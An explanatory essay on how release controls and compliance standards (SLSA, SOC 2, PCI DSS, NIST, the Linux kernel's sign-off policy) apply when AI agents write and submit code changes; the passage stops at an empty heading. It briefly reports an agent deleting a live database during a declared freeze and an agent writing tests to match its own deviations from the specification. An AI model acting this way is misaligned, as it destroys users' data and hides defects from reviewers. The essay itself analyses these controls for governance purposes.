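# Release controls that assume a human author, when AI agents make the changes

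## What do release controls do, and what do they assume about the author of a change?

Release controls are the rules and checks that a software organisation places between an edit and the live systems its customers use, known as production. A change is any modification to code, configuration, data structure or instructions that affects a running system. Most changes do no harm, but they are a common cause of software failures. Google Cloud tells its engineers to look at recent rollouts when something breaks, and to undo the latest one if they can't rule it out as the cause.

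For decades, people proposed nearly all software changes, but that is no longer true. *Someone still has to sign it*, a 2026 essay by the developer Randall, describes AI agents that take a real ticket from a team's backlog, write the code, open it for review and respond to the comments. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands.) Whether release controls still work depends on what they relied on, which is easiest to see by following one change.

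### One change, from edit to production

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the checkout to wait thirty seconds for the bank's answer instead of ten. She edits one line and its test, then saves the change as a commit in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Every commit identifies an author and a committer. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for example, a project member applies a patch that an outsider sent in. The commit record exists so that people can find out, after a failure, what changed and whom to ask. By convention both names are personal names, but Git does not enforce this, and the names have no effect on authentication, so the developer could enter anyone's name.

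Next she opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the shared code (the hosting platform GitLab calls this a merge request). The pull request keeps changes from entering the shared code unseen. The proposer is the person or agent who puts the change forward. At Google Cloud, the equivalent request contains a description of the change's purpose, the modified code, its tests, and the results of the automated tests already run.

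A colleague then reads the change. This second-person review is meant to catch mistakes that the author can't see in her own work. For example, a thirty-second wait at the checkout achieves nothing if another service times out after twenty. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of how developers review AI-written changes, lists knowledge transfer, shared ownership, design feedback and informal mentoring as other benefits of review.

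Required approval makes this habit mandatory. The platform blocks the merge until a set number of eligible reviewers have approved the change. *About protected branches*, the documentation for this feature on the code-hosting site GitHub, also describes two safeguards against someone adding new edits after approval. A team can have GitHub cancel approvals when the content changes, or require that someone other than the last person to push edits approve the newest version. By default, the rules don't apply to people with administrator permissions, but a team can turn that exemption off.

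Separation of duties is the rule that no single actor can both make a change and authorise it. Unlike required approval, which only counts approvals, it restricts who can give them. The idea is older than software. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates it with payroll: the person who authorises a paycheck should not be able to prepare one. The rule is meant to prevent fraud or sabotage by an insider. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes it as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion". Two people can still conspire, but a wrongdoer has to find an accomplice. Google Cloud checks the rule again before changes reach production, using an automated system that admits only changes reviewed and approved by a party other than the author.

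A change advisory board would probably never review the checkout edit, but it might review moving the shop's payment database to a new supplier. CERN, the physics laboratory, defines such a board in its IT glossary as a group that advises the change manager on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes, usually with members from the IT provider, the business and outside suppliers. The board is meant to catch changes that are sound in themselves but conflict with something their authors didn't know about. It is doubtful that boards do this well. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, reports no evidence that formal external review is associated with fewer failed changes, and warns that people so far from a change might not understand its implications.

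Many organisations set the level of scrutiny by how risky a change is. GitLab's *Change Management*, the company's procedure for its own live service, sorts changes into four risk classes. A planned change in the highest class needs two weeks' notice, approval from a senior engineer or manager who should come from a different team, and a spoken go-ahead from the engineer on call. A change in the lowest class needs no approval.

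The last kind of control restricts when changes can be made. A code freeze is a period in which changes are forbidden or need special permission, and a change window is a period in which they are allowed. GitLab imposes its strictest freeze over the US Thanksgiving weekend and from 20 December to 5 January, with an exception for repairs during serious incidents. It imposes a milder freeze every weekend. The main reason is staffing. A bad change that would take an hour to fix on a Tuesday morning may take much longer on Christmas Eve, because fewer people are at work. Google Cloud follows the same reasoning each day. A rollout stage that runs into the night may finish, but no new stage starts until the responsible team's business hours.

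### Five jobs, often inside one control

These controls do five jobs. The commit record and the platform's log of pull requests record who acted. Review and automated tests catch mistakes. Required approval and separation of duties stop one actor from acting alone. Freezes, windows and boards restrict changes to safe times. The fifth job, deterring carelessness and malice, is a by-product of the record and the review, because people take more care when they know that a colleague will read their work and that their name will stay on it. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), a study based on engineers' own accounts, found that engineers share a norm of accountability to their peers. When the reviewer was a language model, that obligation gave way to each engineer's private standards.

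A single control may do several of these jobs, but it can also do one without the others. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) announced a setting for teams that wanted pull requests for tracking or automated testing but did not want approvals to hold up merging. Similarly, GitLab's lowest risk class exists mostly so that others can see what happened.

The distinction matters for agents because an agent can defeat one purpose of a control and leave another intact. A reviewer who skims an agent's pull request and clicks approve has still stopped the agent from acting alone, which is useful if it was about to delete a table, but she has caught almost none of its mistakes. An auditor who sees only the approval can't tell whether she read the change carefully. Randall argues that the assurance regime was always about accountable approval and never about who typed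 the code, and that people conflate the two because for forty years "they happened to be the same person". Later in the essay he qualifies this, conceding that approval may have worked partly because approvers had written enough of the surrounding code to notice when something seemed wrong.

### What the jobs need from the proposer

Few organisations ever wrote down what they expected of a human proposer, because every proposer was human. LLVM, an open-source project that builds compiler tools, has now done so. Under its policy on AI tools, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the work, must read all generated code before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy covers some of the assumptions below, but the others are still mostly implicit.

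**Release controls assume that each account stands for one person.** The software that enforces them can check only accounts. In the two-person rule that NIST describes, the second user can be any authorised user different from the first, and in practice a program checks this by comparing two account names. Different names don't show that two people were involved if one person controls both accounts. If an agent works through the account of its requester, the person who asked it to make the change, the log wrongly attributes the agent's actions to that person. Giving the agent a service account, one that belongs to a program, makes the log accurate but may leave no person accountable for the change. Randall expects auditors to object when agents share a service account and land changes for which no person is accountable.

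Release controls assume that the person proposing a change understands it and can be questioned later. Review consists partly of asking that person questions, such as why a value is thirty seconds and not twenty, and so does the investigation after an outage. Google Cloud notes that an engineer who fixes a bug someone else introduced first has to become familiar with the code. When an agent wrote the code, everyone may have to do this. The agent will still produce an explanation if asked three months later, but unless someone saved the record of the original session, it has to work out the reasons from the code, as anyone else would.

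Reviewers also rely on what they know about the author. At Google Cloud, a developer still training in a programming language needs an additional approval from an expert in that language until she has proved herself. This makes sense only if a developer's past work predicts her later work. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is "stochastic and uneven". A vendor can also replace the model behind an agent overnight without the account name changing.

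**The proposer can be sanctioned.** A developer who pushes through reckless changes loses her colleagues' trust and eventually her job. Separation of duties depends on this threat. Recruiting an accomplice is risky because both people have something to lose, and the colleague may refuse and report the developer. An agent has no job or reputation to lose. Its operator can restrict it or switch it off to prevent a repeat, but that prospect does not reliably make an agent careful, as the prospect of sanctions does a person.

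**Release controls assume that proposer and reviewer err independently.** If developers leave a defect in 10% of changes and reviewers miss 30% of defects (both numbers are invented), then 0.10 × 0.30, or 3% of changes, reach production with a defect. This calculation works only if the 30% holds for the particular defects this author makes. If author and reviewer share a misreading of the specification, the reviewer will miss nearly all the resulting defects. Human teams already have this problem, which is why GitLab's *Platform Leadership Review Guidelines* call for a reviewer from a different team on high-risk changes, for an independent perspective. Agents add new ways to lose independence. For example, a requester who gives an agent a mistaken instruction and then reviews the result is likely to miss the mistake, because the change does what she wanted.

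**Release controls assume that changes arrive at a human pace.** In a team of people, those who write code also review it, so each new author adds a reviewer. An agent adds changes without adding a human reviewer. LLVM's maintainers used to look at almost any change, because posting one signaled interest from someone who might stay and help for years. They now describe new tools as shifting effort from the implementor to the reviewer, and call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more work than the contribution is worth to the project.

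**The proposer hears about an announced rule and follows it.** GitLab announces a freeze in its engineering chat channel and its weekly engineering notes. People read the announcement, or hear about it from someone who has, and nearly all comply. A rule is enforced by instruction if the proposer knows it but could still break it, and by permission if the system refuses the action whatever the proposer decides. It isn't always obvious which kind a team has. According to GitLab's *Deployment safety*, no deployment can run during a configured deploy freeze. But a user's older feedback on GitLab's *Docs* quotes instructions under which the freeze only sets a variable, and each project has to add its own rule to check that variable. A team that forgets to add that rule has a freeze enforced by instruction, but may believe it is enforced by permission.

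Controls that rely on an announcement were usually good enough when people made the changes. An agent may never receive the announcement, particularly if it runs on an autonomous trigger, meaning a schedule or event that starts it without a person asking at that moment. It may also receive the rule and act anyway. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze its user had declared.

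**Release controls assume that a change doesn't alter its proposer.** This holds for a developer who edits the checkout. But an agent's behaviour depends partly on files: its instructions, stored memory, settings, and skills, which are saved packages of instructions for a kind of task. These files may be in the repository where the agent works. When an agent changes them, it makes a self-edit, and anyone who approves a self-edit also approves a somewhat different proposer for every later change. SLSA's *Source*, part of an industry framework for protecting software from tampering, comes close to addressing this problem when it defines a "trusted robot" as automation whose identity and codebase no single party can influence.

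### Three things people mean by "the AI did it"

How many of these assumptions fail depends on what the AI system was allowed to do, and discussions often run three cases together.

In the mildest case, an AI assistant drafts the code, and a person reads it, commits it under her own name and answers for it. LLVM permits this. Every assumption the controls make about the author can still hold, as long as she reads and understands what she submits, but no platform setting can check that.

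In the second case an agent proposes the change and a person merges it. The pull request, the review and the gate all still exist, but the reviewer has no human author to talk to. LLVM bans agents that take action in the project's spaces without human approval. Commercial products mostly work this way too. Randall lists several coding agents that plan, write, test and open pull requests, and found none that merges them. He also points out that agents are kept from merging by protected branches, required reviews and limits on their credentials, where someone has configured these, and not by anything in the agents themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands with its user's credentials, and merging is a command like any other.

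In the third case, an agent changes production directly, by running a command on the live database or altering a live setting. There is no pull request for a second person to read. The only remaining controls are the limits on the agent's permissions and the logs, which people can check afterwards. An agent can move from the second case to the third within a single session if the credentials it uses to open pull requests also give it access to the database.

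Dependabot and Renovate already open pull requests automatically to update the outside libraries a project uses, and many teams let those updates merge with no person involved once the tests pass. Neither bot can answer questions or worry about losing a job. SLSA has a standing exception under which an organisation may let a trusted robot merge changes that two people have not reviewed, and it lists Dependabot as an example. Randall seems right that this is tolerable because a person is still accountable for the decision, which was made in advance. Someone decided once, in a configuration file with an owner, that this narrow class of change could merge if the tests passed. But that person knew the bot would propose a newer version number. A general-purpose agent can propose almost anything, so a team that gives it the same exception is approving changes in advance without knowing what kind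 they will be.

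## Which written standards require a person, and which only require a process?

If a company takes card payments or sells software to banks, its release controls have to meet the written standards that customers, auditors and card companies hold it to. The wording of these standards determines whether an agent's change needs two human approvers, one or none. Most of them predate agents that write production code, so the answer can depend on whether a sentence uses the word "individual", which normally means a person, or "entity", which here means the company.

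Hardly any of the standards require a human author. When they do require people, they nearly always require them as reviewers and approvers, or as managers who are accountable for the whole system of controls.

### Two trusted persons, or an exempt robot

SLSA, the supply-chain framework that lets trusted robots such as Dependabot skip review, is unusually explicit about which roles require a human. Version 1.2 grades a project's source code management at four levels. Level 1 requires only a version control system, such as Git. Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, plus a tamper-resistant record of who made each change and which controls applied at the time. Level 3 also requires the hosting platform to enforce the organisation's own rules continuously. If a team switches off its required tests for an afternoon, it has to restart its claim to Level 3 from a later version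 of the code. Level 4 adds review by two people.

SLSA's first three levels allow an agent to write and merge changes unless the organisation's own rules forbid it. The platform only has to identify the "actors" involved. The administrator role still requires a person. SLSA defines an administrator as a human who can alter the change history or the security policies, so an agent that can turn off branch protection has powers that SLSA reserves for people.

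At Level 4, two or more trusted persons must agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. A trusted person is defined as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The uploader can be one of the two, so a change uploaded by an employee needs one colleague's approval, while a change uploaded by an agent needs two human reviewers. The rule doesn't consider who wrote the code, so an employee who uploads code written entirely by an agent still needs only one colleague's approval.

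*Source integrity threats*, part of SLSA's version 1.0 documentation from 2023, explains that the framework uses two trusted persons as "a proxy" for the intent of the software's producer. Nobody can check directly whether an organisation meant to make a change, but if two authorised people agreed to it, the organisation probably did. The proxy is crude, and the document puts both collusion and reviewers who approve without looking outside the framework's scope. Version 1.2 requires two people to agree to the change, but still only recommends that their reviews cover its security. Level 4 is therefore much weaker evidence that either person understood the change than that both consented to it.

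The 2023 text was stricter about automation and called for two-person review of everything, "even changes authored by robots". Its example was a robot that regenerates a file and submits it without review, so that an attacker who takes over the robot can submit anything. The proposed solution was human review, with a note that this might not be practical and a question about whether locked-down robot accounts should have an exception. Another example shows how an attacker can exploit an exception. A project waives review for documentation, and the attacker gets a malicious program through by naming it evil.md.

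Two-person review was contentious even for changes that people wrote. In an April 2025 post, SLSA's contributors said they had deferred it because they couldn't agree whether to include it. They then made it the top level, because large companies tend to adopt it early while small projects may find it very hard. Agents don't make it easier for small projects, because a lone maintainer who uses agents is still only one trusted person.

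Version 1.2 answers the drafters' question about robots with a "perpetual exception" for trusted ones. A trusted robot must be free of any single party's influence and work in explicitly defined contexts. Those contexts are hard to define for a general coding agent, and anyone who writes the agent's prompt can steer it without touching its codebase. An agent that edits its own instructions is an even harder case. But the organisation decides which robots to trust, so a company could exempt a coding agent and, going by the wording, perhaps still claim Level 4.

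SLSA is looser in the optional controls it suggests for organisations at Level 3 and above. One of these is approval by experts in the affected code, but SLSA calls the approver an "actor", which could include a program.

### Standards that describe a company's process

SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls, often because the provider's customers demand it. The firm uses criteria published by the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Criterion CC8.1 covers changes. In Randall's paraphrase, the entity authorises, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves and implements changes.

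The company is the subject of all those verbs. If an agent develops a change, the company has still developed it, just as if a contractor had done the work. "Acquires" even covers software the company buys without ever learning who wrote it. Randall concludes that CC8.1 "describes a process, not an author", and he is right about the wording.

AICPA lists points of focus under each criterion. Its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says these "may assist management" in designing controls, so they aren't requirements, although Randall notes that auditors build their tests around them. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and two accounting firms summarised the changes differently. The first change management update in Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* is separation of duties, so that "no one can approve or test their own work". EY's *AICPA revises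 guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on change management, about software patches and resilience, and neither concerns separation of duties. Both summaries could be accurate if AICPA reworded an existing point about separation of duties, which EY would not have counted as new.

SOC 2 also treats separation of duties more firmly in CC6.3, the criterion on managing access. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, which lists the 2022 criteria under paraphrased titles, includes separation of duties in the title of CC6.3. A criterion carries more weight than a point of focus, so a company that ignores separation of duties when it grants access has a problem regardless of what the 2022 revision changed in CC8.1.

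Wolf & Company's phrase covers testing as well as approval, which is a problem for coding agents because they usually write the tests for their own code. Randall calls this practice circular, and describes an agent that ignored parts of its specification and then wrote tests to match what it had built. If the agent counts as the developer, it has tested its own work, and a human approval at the end doesn't change that. A company could respond by running tests that the agent didn't write.

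SOC 2 requires a company to have people, but it doesn't require a person for each change. Two of the SOC 2 criteria listed by Open Security Architecture concern building a competent workforce and holding people accountable for internal control, so a company with no accountable employees would fail no matter how good its pipeline was.

According to Randall, ISO 27001:2022, the international standard for managing information security, follows the same pattern. The relevant controls are A.8.32 on change management, A.8.25 on secure development, A.8.29 on security testing and A.5.3 on segregation of duties (another name for separation of duties). Auditors sample change tickets, approvals and test results. They also check access settings to confirm that whoever wrote a change couldn't release it. An agent with its own restricted account can pass the access check as well as a person can.

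Randall adds that traceability requires a named identity on the change and a different one on the approval, with someone answerable behind it. This is a claim about what auditors accept, and it doesn't appear in the titles of these controls. It may well be correct, but a company that disputes it with its auditor would be disputing customary audit practice.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on financial reporting, applies to software changes less directly. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting, and section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's reports. Neither section mentions software changes, but auditors examine them because a faulty change to a billing system can misstate revenue. Most companies assess their controls against the COSO framework, which the AICPA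 also followed in writing its criteria, so the evidence is much the same as for CC8.1. It must show that someone authorised, tested and approved the change, and that the developer couldn't release it alone. The human signatures the law requires are on the financial reports, not on the software changes.

Some safety standards are stricter about each step. Randall points to DO-178C for aircraft software, IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for cars. He says they call for a trail from requirement to code to test, with a named responsible engineer at every stage, but admits that he doesn't work in those fields. If he is right, an agent could still write the code, but an engineer would have to take responsibility for it before anyone reviewed it.

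### Payment cards: strict only if people do the reviewing

Requirement 6.2.3.1 of PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment card data, requires human reviewers only when a company manually reviews its own software before release. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed* reproduces the requirement from version 4.0.1. "Individuals other than the originating code author" who know about secure coding and review techniques must review each change. Management must then review and approve it.

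The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*, a paraphrase of the requirement, indicates that the reviewer cannot also be the manager. A person with formal responsibility for controlling releases counts as management, provided they are neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore involves at least two people besides the author, whether the author is a colleague or an agent.

The condition at the start matters because the parent requirement allows code reviews to be manual, automated or a mixture of the two, as WithPCI also records. This means 6.2.3.1 doesn't apply to a company that relies entirely on automated review. The standard sets strict rules for human review where a company uses it, but doesn't require the company to use it. Other PCI DSS requirements still apply to the release, and auditors may have views on whether a given tool is good enough.

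An organization's own policy can also be stricter than the standard. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, written to comply with PCI DSS, requires review by individuals other than the author, and doesn't limit that requirement to manual reviews as the standard does. A team there would have to get the policy changed before relying on automated review alone.

### What NIST means by an individual

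NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt by choice. Each control has a short statement of what an organisation must do, followed by a discussion that explains it. Organisations can strengthen a control by adding enhancements. Three controls deal directly with changes.

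CM-3 requires a process in which an organisation reviews each proposed change that falls under its control, approves or rejects it after considering the effects on security and privacy, and keeps a record. Its statement doesn't specify who approves the change. However, the discussion of a neighbouring control, CM-4, assigns the analysis of these effects to "organizational personnel" with suitable skills. An enhancement to CM-3 also puts security and privacy representatives on the body that oversees changes, and CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists this enhancement in the standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems.

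AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to set access rights accordingly. NIST almost certainly meant people, because it uses other words for programs elsewhere in the catalogue. AC-6 limits the access of users "or processes acting on behalf of users", and the rules for audit records list individuals separately from other subjects and entities. The login banner, which warns of civil and criminal penalties, is required only where human users log in. But the discussion of AC-5 also describes dividing work among "different individuals or roles", and a program can hold a role.

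CM-5 requires access restrictions on changes. Its discussion adds that organisations permit "only qualified and authorized individuals" to access systems in order to initiate changes. This wording is the closest of any covered here to a general requirement that a person propose changes. Read literally, it would rule out Dependabot and agents that start changes on a schedule. But the phrase is in the discussion rather than the binding statement, and a literal reading fits badly with the rest of the catalogue, which includes an enhancement for implementing changes automatically.

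The strictest requirement for people is an enhancement to CM-5 called dual authorization, which NIST also calls "two-person control". Where an organisation adopts it for a component, two qualified people must approve and implement any change to that component. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it. Level 4 of SLSA also requires two people, but it doesn't require them to be competent to judge the change or accountable for it.

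| Standard | Operative words | Is a human required, and in which role? |
|---|---|---|
| SLSA Levels 1 to 3 | Identify "actors"; keep history; enforce the organisation's rules | Only as administrator |
| SLSA Level 4 | "two or more trusted persons" agree | Yes: uploader and reviewer, or two reviewers. Trusted robots may be exempt |
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | The entity authorises, tests, approves and implements changes | Not for each change |
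| ISO 27001, A.8.32 and A.5.3 | Change management; segregation of duties | Not as author. Randall expects auditors to want an accountable approver |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 302 and 404 | Management assesses controls; officers certify reports | Yes, as managers and certifying officers |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | "individuals other than the originating code author", then management | Yes, if review is manual: a reviewer and a separate manager |
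| NIST CM-3 | Review changes; approve or disapprove | Not specified |
| NIST AC-5 | "duties of individuals requiring separation" | Implied, in roles the organisation defines |
| NIST CM-5 | Restrict access for making changes | Only in the discussion, as initiator |
| NIST CM-5, dual authorization | "two qualified individuals" | Yes: two accountable people who approve and implement |

### One agent and one employee

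Suppose an agent at the online shop rewrites the code that retries failed card payments and opens the pull request from its own service account. One employee, who didn't ask for the change, reads and approves it, and it goes live.

Only one trusted person agreed to the change, so it fails Level 4 of SLSA unless the organization has exempted the agent as a trusted robot. It can still meet Levels 1 to 3. If a second employee had uploaded the agent's code from her own account, the change would have met Level 4 with the same reviewer.

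It also fails PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 if the employee's reading was the shop's code review. She is a valid reviewer if she knows secure coding, but someone else has to give the management approval. The shop can comply by adding a manager, or by making an automated tool the official code review, so that 6.2.3.1 no longer applies and the employee only approves the release. The second option complies even though it involves less human scrutiny.

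When an AI agent makes a change, the company probably still satisfies SOC 2 and ISO 27001 if it followed its own process and the agent's account couldn't release the change alone. The tests are the weak point if the agent wrote all of them. A Sarbanes-Oxley auditor would probably reason the same way, but the Act itself doesn't settle the question.

Under NIST's catalogue, the change meets CM-3 if the employee considered its effects on security and privacy. It fails dual authorization if the shop has adopted that for its payment code. It's unclear whether the change meets AC-5. The agent made the change and the employee approved it, so no individual did both. But AC-5 is meant to make abuse difficult without an accomplice, and only one person was involved here. If she controlled the agent's instructions, she could have had it write malicious code and then approved it.

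The results get worse if the employee requested the change herself. Even though she didn't write the code, approving it begins to look like approving her own work. PCI DSS refers to the "originating" author, which could mean the agent that produced the code or the person who asked for it. Code-hosting platforms have had to decide how to treat the requester in their approval rules, but the standards mostly haven't.

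### Official guidance on agents

NIST has started work that could settle some of this. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes a planned series of guidelines, called overlays, for applying the catalogue to particular uses of AI. (The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write that in place of "artificial intelligence".) An overlay for agents would be the natural place to explain whether an agent can hold one of the duties that AC-5 separates.

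NIST has made slow progress on its AI overlays. It issued a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to publish the first draft overlay for comment early in the fiscal year that began that October. By 20 October 2026, it had added only an annotated outline for predictive AI, and its overlays for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals.

A separate NIST project deals with agent identity. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still asking industry how a company might identify its agents and how access standards might have to change. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would look at ways to trace each action to the nonhuman identity that performed it, and then to the human who delegated the authority. In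 a later post that drew on public comments, NIST warned against sharing credentials, because accountability depends on verifying which "individual or service" is acting.

A reliable trail back to the person who delegated the work would help most with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and Sarbanes-Oxley, where the auditor wants to find someone answerable. It would help less with SLSA Level 4, PCI DSS or dual authorization, each of which also requires a second person.

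## What does the author line of a commit tell you when an agent wrote the change?

Tracing a change back to whoever delegated it usually starts at the commit, because that record stays with the code when someone copies it. Git's author line is supposed to name whoever wrote the change. When an agent wrote it, the line more often names the person who agreed to take responsibility for it, and sometimes only the person whose computer the agent was using.

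### What Git stores

Suppose that an agent at the online shop lengthens the checkout's wait for the bank, at the request of a developer called Ines Falk. She checks the work and commits it. Slightly simplified, the commit might look like this:

```
tree       9c1f02...
parent     41d7be...
author     Shop Agent <agent@shop.example>   12 May 2026 14:03
committer  Ines Falk <ines@shop.example>     12 May 2026 14:20
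signature  (made with Ines Falk's key)

Wait 30 seconds for the bank at checkout

Some banks take more than 10 seconds to answer at busy times.

Requested-by: Ines Falk <ines@shop.example>
Agent-Model: examplemodel-3.1
Agent-Session: 4471
Signed-off-by: Ines Falk <ines@shop.example>
```

The first two lines identify the state of the files after the change and the commit that came before it. Git computes the commit's identifier from the whole record, so nobody can alter a field later without producing a different commit. But the record can be false from the start, because Git accepts any name as author or committer. It normally copies both from the settings on the machine where it runs. If the agent works on Falk's machine and nobody has changed those settings, both lines will carry her name even if she was away when the agent made the commit.

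The signature is optional, and it is the only one of these fields that gives cryptographic evidence of who made the commit. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed this exact record. But that shows only that the signer had access to the key. Falk can sign a commit that names the agent, or a stranger, as its author. If she has left her key unlocked, an agent on her machine can sign with it, and the signature will be valid even if she has never seen the commit. Signatures also disappear when someone combines or reorders commits before merging them, because Git replaces the signed commits with new ones.

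The last four lines are trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of the message that programs can search for. Git lets people invent trailers and doesn't check whether they are true. The shop made up the first three. The fourth, Signed-off-by, has an agreed meaning in many projects, but an agent can type it as easily as any other line.

Teams that use agents have settled on several conventions for filling in these fields, and some combine them, as the shop does.

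| Convention | Who the author line names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's work committed under a person's name | The person | That an agent took part |
| Agent as co-author | The person, with a trailer for the agent | How much each of them wrote |
| Agent as author, with its own account | The agent | Who asked, unless another field names the requester |
| Link to the agent's session log | Either | Everything, if someone deletes the log |

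Giving the agent its own author line best fits Git's definition of an author. It also affects approval on platforms such as GitLab, whose rules can treat authors and committers differently. Listing the agent as a co-author is awkward because a co-author normally shares responsibility for the work. Linux kernel developers encountered this problem in 2025.

### The sign-off in the Linux kernel

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email their changes as patches to maintainers who each look after part of the code. Every patch needs a Signed-off-by trailer, with which the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The DCO states that the contributor wrote the patch or otherwise has the right to submit it under the project's licence, and accepts a permanent public record of it. The project introduced the DCO in 2004, while the company SCO was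 claiming in court that Linux contained its code. Maintainers who pass a patch along add their own sign-offs, so the finished commit lists a chain of people who vouched for it.

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation forbids agents to add a sign-off, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An agent that finds and fixes a bug may commit the fix without a sign-off, but it "must never send anything itself".

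The kernel's README includes instructions for language models to follow these rules, but Git doesn't prevent an agent from typing a person's name after "Signed-off-by".

Even honest developers mostly can't know everything they certify when they sign off on a model's output. They can't see which texts the model learned from, so they can't easily tell whether its output copies somebody's code. The sign-off identifies who took that risk but doesn't reduce it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes a maintainer, Michal Hocko, asking how anyone was supposed to check for copying. Sasha Levin, who later drafted the kernel's AI policy, replied that the submitter's sign-off was there for that purpose. Corbet was not much reassured, because submitters are unlikely to be better placed than maintainers to judge the copyright status of a model's output.

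### How Linux adopted a disclosure tag and then dropped it

The argument began with a June 2025 talk in which Levin described a kernel patch he had generated with a language model. According to Corbet, this surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

David Alan Gilbert then proposed a Generated-by trailer for every tool that creates patches, including older ones such as Coccinelle, a program that makes the same edit across many files. Levin preferred the existing Co-developed-by trailer. But the kernel normally requires a co-developer to sign off too, and Levin insisted that a model must not sign off. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a new trailer, Assisted-by, which implies no shared responsibility.

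Other developers thought the project should first decide whether it wanted such patches at all. Mark Brown worried that people would use the tools without saying so, regardless of the rules, and saw some value in encouraging them to be open about it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued on the mailing list in November 2025 that the rules shouldn't treat AI as special, and that contributors should disclose when any tool helped with a patch and explain how they used it.

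The kernel's leading maintainers reached a consensus at their annual summit, and Levin, in *[PATCH] README*, turned it into a policy. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, said he would apply it "if nobody screams", and later reported that nobody had. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, the policy shipped with Linux 7.0.

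Under that version of the Linux kernel documentation, a contributor who had used AI was to add a line in the format `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`. The example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, in which coccinelle and sparse are specialised analysis tools. The line left out ordinary tools such as text editors.

In July 2026 Corbet recalled that developers had two uses in mind for the model's name. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, the project could find the commits that the ruling might affect. It could do the same if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't guess whether the name would ever prove useful for either purpose.

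Christian Brauner, another kernel developer, saw the tags mostly as free advertising for AI companies. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) in the same debate, objected on more practical grounds that some developers use unreleased products whose names aren't public. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed Brauner's shorter version, `Assisted-by: LLM`, which was in the Linux kernel documentation by September. Ryabitsev suggested recording the kind of help instead, as in `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to add this.

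Dropping the model's name meant that a search could no longer pick out one model's commits, so both of the uses that Corbet remembered were lost. Only a signal to reviewers remained. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended it in an exchange that Koolstra (2026) quotes. He said he didn't care if contributors made up a name, as long as he knew to review the patch as a model's work.

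On 8 October 2026, at their summit in Prague, the maintainers decided to drop the tag, and Kroah-Hartman now supported its removal. The current policy doesn't mention the tag.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to disclose any meaningful amount of tool-generated content. They should name the tools, identify the parts affected and explain how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts, and after a longer session they should summarise them. Spelling fixes, code completion and mechanical renaming are exempt. The October proposal did not change these guidelines, so the headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) is overstated.

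The maintainers did change where they want this information. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the decision, quotes a summit report saying it should go in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers read that email, but it isn't part of the commits. LPAR complains that when someone finds a terrible defect, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a language model introduced it. That is mostly right, because investigators can no longer search the code's history for every commit that involved a language model, which was the main advantage of having a tag. A determined investigator can still look up the letter for one suspicious commit in the kernel's public mailing list archives.

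### How much AI use goes undisclosed

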